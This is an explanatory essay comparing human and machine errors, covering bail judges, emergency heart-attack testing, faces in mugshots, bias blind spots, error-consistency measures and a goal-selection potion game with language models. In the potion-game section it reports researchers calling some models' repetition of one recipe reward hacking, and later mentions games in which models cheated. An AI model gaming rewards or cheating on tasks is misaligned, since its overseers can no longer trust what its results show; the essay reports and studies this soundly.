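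The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges, and its decisions would have turned out better than the judges' own. Such a program reproduces the judges' general habits but leaves out whatever made a judge treat one defendant differently from similar ones. If those departures had mostly reflected insight gained in the courtroom, leaving them out should have made the decisions worse.

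### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors in an emergency department must decide which patients to test for a blocked artery in the heart. The definitive test requires threading an instrument into the arteries. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors ordered this test or a cheaper exercise test in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients they tested were then treated for a blockage.

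The researchers trained a program to predict, from 16,405 pieces of information about each patient, whether a test would lead to treatment. They then tried it on patients it had not learned from. Among the patients doctors had tested, 1% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk turned out to need treatment, compared with 55% of those in the highest tenth.

On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, well below the $150,000 that American health economists often treat as acceptable. But about 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year saved, and for the fifth of tests on the lowest-risk patients, the figure was about $1.35 million.

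Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, including most of the group with the highest predicted risk. This alone does not show that the doctors were wrong, because they could see and talk to the patients, and the program clearly overestimated the risk of untested patients. When the researchers added readings from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients who had a reading.

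Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. In the small group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk reaches 2%.

Among high-risk untested patients who did not even have an ECG, 4.3% had a serious problem or died. This suggests that doctors missed the danger, rather than recognising it and thinking these patients too frail for treatment. If they had recognised it, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs.

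Better evidence comes from comparing shifts. Staff on some shifts order more tests than others, and patients do not choose their shift. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift rather than a low-testing one made no measurable difference to health. For the highest-risk patients, it lowered the death rate over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This comparison does not require the program to be right about any individual, but it provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

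Finding both errors helps to identify their cause. If doctors earned money from each test but judged risk correctly, they would test too many low-risk patients but still test everyone at high risk. Doctors also left high-risk patients untested, which suggests that they misjudged the risk.

Doctors seem to misjudge whom to test in two ways. They weighed the variables they used fairly well, but neglected many others that had small effects individually and large effects together. The statistical model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms. A patient with chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than another patient with the same predicted risk.

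Earlier psychologists had concluded that simple formulas beat experts because experts use overly complicated rules. The heart-attack study found the opposite. A possible explanation from research on heuristics is that simple rules do best when data are scarce, and the study's program had thousands of past tests to learn from.

### When a better prediction is evidence of a mistake

An expert may have good reasons to disagree with an accurate program. The expert may have information the program lacks, or may want something other than the outcome it predicts. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can rule out these explanations. If a judge may care about every characteristic of a defendant, any decision can be justified by some set of goals, as in "rational analysis". If jailed defendants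 could have behaved in any way had they been released, any decision can also be justified by some private information.

According to Rambachan, the New York comparison assumed that all judges had the same goals and equally good private information, and that their goals did not vary with the defendant's characteristics. Rambachan's own test examines one judge at a time and assumes less. It allows some characteristics, such as race and age, to affect how much the judge minds jailing someone, but assumes that the others, such as a history of missing court, matter only as evidence of risk.

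Suppose a strict judge sees two groups of defendants of the same race and age, one with clean records and one with many missed court dates. Lenient judges release 95% of the clean-record group, and 8% of the group are released and then miss court. Even if all of the detained 5% would have missed court, the rate of missed court dates for the whole group could not exceed 13%.

The strict judge releases 70% of the defendants with clean records, and 5% of the group are released and miss court. At most another 8% of the group would have missed court if released, and all of them are among the 30% she jails. So at most 8/30, or about 27%, of the clean-record defendants she jails would have missed court. If 40% of the people she releases from the other group miss court, she is jailing people who are less likely, on average, to miss court than some of those she releases.

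Private information, such as what a judge learns in the courtroom, can't justify this pattern. A judge who predicted accurately would release people below some level of risk and jail those above it, so the people she released from one group could not be riskier on average than those she jailed from the other.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. About half of them failed. With 25 separate tests, a few judges might fail by chance. After correcting for this, the researchers concluded that at least 20% made systematic mistakes.

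These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and most of these mistakes involved Black defendants. Decisions about people in the middle of the range passed the test. The doctors also erred at both ends of the range, as one would expect from people who use only part of the evidence about risk.

The test still depends on what it assumes about judges' goals. Suppose judges are reluctant to jail parents of small children, and these parents miss court more often because they cannot find childcare. If the records do not show who has children, the test could count compassion as a bad prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several assumptions about which recorded characteristics judges care about, and the share of judges who failed the test stayed between 20% and 32%.

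The choice of outcome made more difference. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they allowed for judges weighing missed court dates, violent crime and other crime separately, the figure was 20% again. A judge who cares mainly about violence can look careless if the researcher counts every arrest equally. Arrests are also only a proxy for crime, as they are in predictive policing.

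Judges may also have less admirable goals, such as avoiding blame. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received a program's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright favours the explanation that judges fear being blamed if a defendant they release commits a violent crime, and that a recommendation helps protect them. Such judges may already predict risk correctly, in which case better predictions alone would not change their decisions. But fear of blame should make judges too strict, so it does not explain why some released defendants at the highest risk.

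### Features of faces that predict jail

A program can also help researchers notice an influence on experts' decisions that nobody had thought to look for. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained programs to predict whether judges in a North Carolina county would jail a defendant. One program used the defendant's charge, criminal record, age and sex, and another used only the defendant's mugshot.

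The two programs together scored 0.780 at telling jailed defendants from released ones, on the scale used for the pneumonia detector, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the photograph alone scored 0.625, so the photograph accounted for about 45% of the improvement over guessing (0.125 / 0.280). On another measure of accuracy, its share was 27%.

Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of photograph-based ratings 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

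Race, skin colour, age and sex did not explain the result, nor did features psychologists already knew affected people's reactions to faces, such as attractiveness and apparent trustworthiness. Together these accounted for 22.3% of the variation in the ratings. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed. The program remained highly predictive after the researchers allowed for these guesses, so it had apparently found something that people do not readily see.

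To find out what in a face affected the program's rating, the researchers altered photographs to make the rating as high or as low as possible while changing little else. Comparing two real faces would have suggested many false explanations, because real faces differ in so many ways. To avoid seeing only what they expected, the researchers had online participants study the altered pairs. Participants earned money for guessing which face had the higher rating and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%.

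The participants then described the difference, and many said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group rated the original photographs for grooming, and their answers matched the program's ratings. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of equally well-groomed faces. This time participants noticed that some faces were wider or heavier.

Defendants' grooming and the heaviness of their faces both predicted whether judges jailed them. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall. They jailed the best-groomed quarter 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced quarter. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

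Judges might have been using faces as a clue to risk. To check this, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared three relationships:

- A rise of 10 points in the photograph-based rating went with a rise of 7.0 points in the chance of jail.
- A rise of 10 points in the predicted risk of rearrest went with a rise of 6.1 points in the chance of jail.
- Among defendants who went free, a rise of 10 points in the photograph-based rating went with a rise of 6.1 points in the rate of rearrest.

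If judges reacted to faces only as signs of risk, the last figure would have to be 11.4 (10 × 7.0 / 6.1, before rounding). The researchers could not observe rearrests among the 23.3% of defendants whom judges had jailed. For the overall average to reach 11.4, the figure for this group would have to be 28.8, nearly five times as high as among those who went free. The researchers considered this implausible and tentatively concluded that judges were making a mistake.

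In a laboratory experiment, people playing the part of a judge saw criminal records with randomly altered faces. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well groomed or had thinner faces. This shows that such features can sway people's decisions, but it does not establish that grooming or face shape causes judges to jail people, because the participants were not judges and nobody's freedom depended on their answers.

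### Seeing one's own bias in a program

Most people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether algorithms could help people notice their own biases. Participants made decisions and then judged how much biases such as those based on race, sex and age had influenced those decisions. They saw more bias in the decisions of algorithms trained on their choices than in the choices themselves.

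A program trained on people's choices can exaggerate a bias, as happened with the judgements of sad and happy faces described earlier, so participants might simply have been right. But the effect also appeared when no algorithm was involved. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the researchers sometimes showed participants their own ratings and said an algorithm had produced them, so the only difference was whose decisions participants thought they were judging.

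Participants saw about as much bias in the algorithms as in other people's decisions, so they seem to have been unusually generous to themselves rather than unusually suspicious of machines. They also thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but did not think this about legitimate considerations such as user reviews. The difference persisted when they could earn a bonus for matching another participant's assessment of the same decisions. However, the bonus rewarded agreement, so the result does not prove that the harsher assessment was accurate.

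A program can also expose a bias by combining many decisions. A manager who prefers a man to an equally qualified woman can usually find a reason in any single case, but those reasons are less convincing if the manager chooses the man in 70 of 100 such cases. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* points out that adding up decisions in this way can reveal biases in whole organisations.

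Participants were also more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them. The researchers hope to use this to train people to recognise their biases, but Morewedge acknowledges in Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* that the work is at an early stage. Correcting a rating that seems to come from a program is easier than making the next decision differently. And in the experiments where people adopted a program's errors, nobody had asked them to look for bias.

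### Whether programs are easier to correct than people

How easily an auditor can find a bias depends on what kind of bias it is.

| Kind of bias | Auditing a program | Auditing a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to something irrelevant, such as a face | Change that one feature and run the program again | Compare many similar cases, because a judge will remember a case heard twice |
| Misjudging risk | Compare its predictions with what happened | Infer the predictions from choices, then compare them with what happened |
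| Pursuing the wrong goal | Read the training target | Infer the goal from choices or incentives |

Programs have the advantage in every row, but it is smallest for misjudged risk, because the outcomes may be missing for both programs and people. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* applies the same measure of unjustified disparity to human and machine decisions. For police searches, it uses the stops in which officers did search someone to estimate how likely each person was to be carrying a weapon. If officers searched some groups only when they had unusually strong suspicions, those estimates could be wrong for the people in those groups who weren't searched.

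Correcting a program can be quick. Changing the target of the health program that used cost as a stand-in for need removed most of its measured bias. The heart-attack study shows why people are harder to correct. Staff on the shifts that tested least ordered fewer useless tests, but they tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts that tested most. Paying doctors to test less could therefore reduce useless tests but leave more high-risk patients untested. More experienced doctors matched their tests to risk slightly better, which suggests that doctors can learn, although the difference may also arise because less accurate doctors are more likely to leave the job.

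Hertwig et al. (2023), in *Blinding to circumvent human biases*, discuss withholding information that could bias a decision. This remedy is available for both people and programs. A judge who decided from a written file could not react to the defendant's face, but would also lose any useful information from meeting the defendant. Blinding a program is easier but may achieve little if other inputs carry the same information. The health program, for example, was biased even though it never received patients' race.

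The advantages of programs also depend on whether people can inspect and change them. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have consulted about more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables that its owner does not disclose. *Psychological AI* reports that it is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Outsiders can compare its scores with outcomes, but they cannot read its rule or change it. In that respect it is no easier to correct than a judge, and a faulty program can affect far more cases than one judge can.

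Correcting a program may not correct the decisions it informs, because a person usually makes them. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, in some cases with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of a prison or jail sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. The judges apparently interpreted the same kind of information differently depending on the defendant's wealth.

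Replacing the judge would avoid this problem but would also discard what the judge knows. Rambachan simulated replacing the New York judges who made systematic mistakes, in some or all of their cases, and measured the results by a weighted combination of missed court dates and time in jail. Letting a program decide only the cases at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, never made the results worse and improved them by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case made them up to 25% worse under some weightings. Both figures describe the worst outcome consistent with the data, because nobody can observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved. A judge can therefore make predictable mistakes about the safest and riskiest defendants and still decide the remaining cases better than the program would.

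## Where human and machine errors differ

A program may decide some cases better than the New York judges and others worse, which a single error rate would not show. An error rate can also make people and machines look different when they are not, if they were tested under different conditions.

### What makes a comparison fair

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, which is what a person or system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Poor performance can come from a limit that has little to do with the knowledge in question. In the paper's example, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their favourite toys, but this may be only because they cannot yet control their hands.

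Firestone suggests three ways to allow for such limits: give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The second helped explain why image-recognition networks had labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to pick a label from a fixed list and could not answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

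Some differences remain after this treatment. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did little or no better than guessing at telling whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone accepts this as a real difference because people and networks chose between the same two answers, and human limits cannot explain why people did better.

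In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) warns that it is also unfair to judge machines by an exaggerated idea of human ability, a mistake Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Anyone who assumes that people reason dispassionately and know their own motives will mark a machine down for failings that people share. The obvious remedy is to test people too, but many researchers don't, or don't say how they did. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports introducing tests in which AI models answer questions about pictures. About half gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested.

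Kang and colleagues then collected answers to 960 such questions from 153 people and 20 models. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and first read the question either before or after seeing the picture. When they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, people were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of the models did better. When they read the question first and had no time limit, people were right 81.0% of the time, and only six models did better. Both comparisons used the same set of model answers.

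Letting people see the question first and take unlimited time is closer to how most of these models work, because the models process the question and the picture together. But people still could not zoom in. On V*, which tests small details in large pictures, they scored only 60.6%, although the test's creators had reported a human score of 98.95%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used only some of the questions and cut the options to two. Fewer options should have made the test easier, though, so the fixed screen size probably held people back.

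### Failing on different cases

Two learners can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced a measure of this, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Two learners agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong, and the measure compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by luck:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

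Suppose a person and a program each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about four (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 68%. Their actual agreement depends on how many errors they share.

| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1.00 |
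| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 68 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the number has a simple interpretation when accuracies are equal. We would expect a value of 0.25 if the program copied a quarter of its results from the person and was right or wrong independently on the rest. In the example, the 25 copied results would include five errors on average, and the other 75 would include three shared errors by chance, which gives the eight in the table. This interpretation is not evidence that the program learned from anyone.

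Unequal accuracy limits how high the value can go. If the program gets 95 pictures right and the person 80, the value cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person also missed all five pictures that the program missed. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 cases, the range of uncertainty can be about 0.2 wide. Many published differences between vision models were too small to distinguish from chance, though the evidence for a gap between people and machines was stronger.

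Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compared the errors that people and vision models made on distorted pictures, which people saw for a fifth of a second. People's error consistency with one another averaged 0.43, while a leading vision model's consistency with people was 0.28. Blurring the pictures before the model processed them raised this to 0.37. The blur roughly matches the detail that human vision picks up in so short a time, so much of the gap seems to have come from differences in what people and the model could see. But blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and this match may explain some of the improvement.

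Other recent results are similar. In Kang and colleagues' study, the highest agreement between a model and people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. *LAION-C* (2025) reports agreement of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people. People also differ a good deal among themselves. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

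Even a high value on this measure would not show that human and machine errors share a cause. Some pictures are hard for anyone, and the measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the person says "dog" and the program says "teapot".

Models that work with text find different questions hard than people do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, while 18 models did best on mathematics and worst on images. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the subjects can be compared. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the best AI agents matched people's accuracy at finding answers in a large collection of documents but got largely different questions right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, reports that changing a single word in an everyday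 question about cause and effect could make people and language models fail in similar ways.

### Choosing one's own goals

Nearly all such tests set the goal for the learner. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let people and models choose what to learn. On each turn of their game, a player picks one of six potions, tries to brew it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order, and then finds out whether the recipe worked. Some recipes share parts, so knowing one can help with another. After 144 turns, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes could be worked out from the others.

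The researchers compared 175 people, who had played the game on a screen for an earlier study, with 50 runs of a text version by each of five models. One model, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. The table gives averages. Variety is the entropy of a player's choices, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. It ranges from 0, when a player always picks the same potion, to 1.79, when a player picks all six equally often.

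| Player | Correct while learning | Correct on the six potions in the test | Picked the same potion again | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen typically found one recipe and kept using it. Both scored close to 17% on the test, about what a player who knows one of the six recipes would get. People made more mistakes but learned more. They also tended to try ingredients in a fixed order, so that they only had to remember the last combination they had tried. No model did this nearly as often. Gemini came closest to people in its choice of goals, but its runs varied less than people did.

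Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as reward hacking. That term seems too strong, because the game let players choose their own goals and did not tell them about the test. Repeating a successful recipe is a mistake only for a player who wants to learn the other recipes. The human players apparently wanted to learn them, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

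Asking models to reason step by step changed some results but not the overall pattern. GPT-5's accuracy while learning rose to 99%, but it picked the same potion again 98% of the time and scored only 32% on the test. Qwen repeated its choice less often, 69% of the time, and its test score doubled to 38%. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to act as the university students in the original study. GPT-5 still repeated its choice 95% of the time, while Gemini went through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times per game, compared with about twice for people.

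Claude's low score shows why Firestone's distinction matters. When the researchers kept the game's structure but replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's accuracy while learning rose from 7% to 45%. Claude therefore had more of the necessary ability than its score with potions showed. With invented words in place of potions, it scored only 17%.

A game with six fixed goals and no real stakes is very different from choosing a career or a research project. Fifty runs of one model are also more like one person playing 50 times with no memory of earlier games than like 50 different people, so it is unsurprising that they varied less. The text format does not seem to explain the results, because the conclusions held when GPT-5.4, a later model, played the on-screen version. Developers have since released stronger models, and Gemini's results suggest that not all language models focus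 narrowly on one recipe.

### Differences that could break a parallel

People and machines can respond differently to the same learning problem because their background knowledge, memory or needs differ. Each difference should affect some errors more than others.

A learner with more examples should make fewer small-sample errors, and one with more varied examples should rely less on shortcuts. Machines seem to need far more examples than people. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in a lifetime. Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. A baby who sees ten to twelve distinct images a second gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of a toy in ten minutes of play, and the brain may replay them later.

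The evidence is clearer that the kind of data matters. When people are shown a cat with the texture of elephant skin, they see a cat, while many networks have answered "elephant". Firestone describes how networks relied on shape after researchers retrained them on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the answer.

A learner who knows why a pattern exists should be better at recognising when it will mislead. The doctors who rejected the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients are good evidence of this, because they knew that patients with asthma received extra care. But this doesn't show that people are generally better than machines at reasoning about causes. Buckner treats it as an open question whether networks can learn to tell causes from correlations, and notes that many people confuse the two. People and machines also share failures on everyday causal questions, which counts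 against a sharp divide between them.

**Memory.** People who can consider only a few outcomes at a time may do well to exaggerate extreme ones. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, gives the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagined five random pulls of the trigger would have a 40% chance of never imagining the bullet. To get a more stable estimate from a few samples, people should imagine each outcome in proportion to

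probability × size of the gain or loss

If death counts as a loss of 1,000 and survival as a gain of 1, a person deciding whether to play Russian roulette should think of the bullet 99.5% of the time. This overstates how likely death is but leads quickly to the right decision. A machine that can examine every outcome does not need this bias. Kraishan's finding that seven language models showed no reliable availability bias is consistent with this, but those models differ from people in many other ways. Molinaro and colleagues tested memory more directly by limiting how much of the game's history models could see. The models still did not try ingredients in the orderly way people do, so a larger memory does not by itself explain that difference.

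Bodily needs such as hunger, tiredness and pain should affect errors in which people act against their own considered judgement. When Griffiths presented this theory, Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even when they know it is bad for them. Griffiths agreed that limited computing power does not explain every such case. A program has no inherited taste for sugar, so it should make errors of this kind only if it copies them from human writing or if its training rewards something similar. The potion game cannot test this prediction because nothing in the game depended on a bodily need. A direct test would be to vary how hungry or tired people are and see which of their errors change.

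**Social accountability.** People who expect to answer for their conduct should be less willing to cheat openly and more inclined to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The loophole experiments fit this, since people expected others to use loopholes when refusing openly would have bad consequences. Albright's study of bail judges also suggests that fear of blame affects real decisions. A language model can respond to instructions about blame, but it usually has no job or lasting reputation to lose. In Roth and colleagues' games, the threat of replacement had little effect on cheating, but the threat was for losing rather than for cheating, so it did not closely test accountability.

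### Whether Centaur models thought or predicts choices

If a model reproduced people's errors under many conditions, psychologists might use it to study the causes of those errors. Binz and colleagues had a similar aim for Centaur, the model they presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They say it predicts people's behaviour better than models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Critics dispute what such predictions show. Orr and colleagues (2025) refer in their paper's subtitle to "the limits of prediction as explanation", and Xie and Zhu (2025) suggest in their title that Centaur "may have learned a shortcut".

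A shortcut could produce good predictions. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model could predict this from the record without using any information about what the buttons do. A psychologist's model usually specifies a process, such as revising an estimate after each reward, and researchers can look for signs of that process in people. Centaur's weights do not specify a process in a form that anyone can easily read. A supporter of Centaur could reply that an accurate predictor is still useful, because it shows how much regularity in behaviour the psychologists' models have missed.

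The best way to predict behaviour also depends on the purpose of the prediction. Always guessing the most common choice can give the most accurate predictions for individuals, but it implies that everyone chooses the same thing. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off among 20 models. General-purpose language models tended to underestimate how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that variety but were often worse at predicting individuals.

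The potion game is a harder test for Centaur than predicting the next choice in a person's record, because Centaur has to produce the whole sequence of choices itself. It picked easy potions about as often as people did, but learned less and switched goals more often. When Molinaro and colleagues set the randomness of its output to zero, Centaur picked the same potion again 99% of the time, compared with 35% before. Its apparent exploration may therefore have come mostly from random sampling, whereas people seemed to explore in order to learn. These results count against using Centaur as a stand-in for people who set their own goals, though they do not contradict the claim that it predicts choices well in other experiments.
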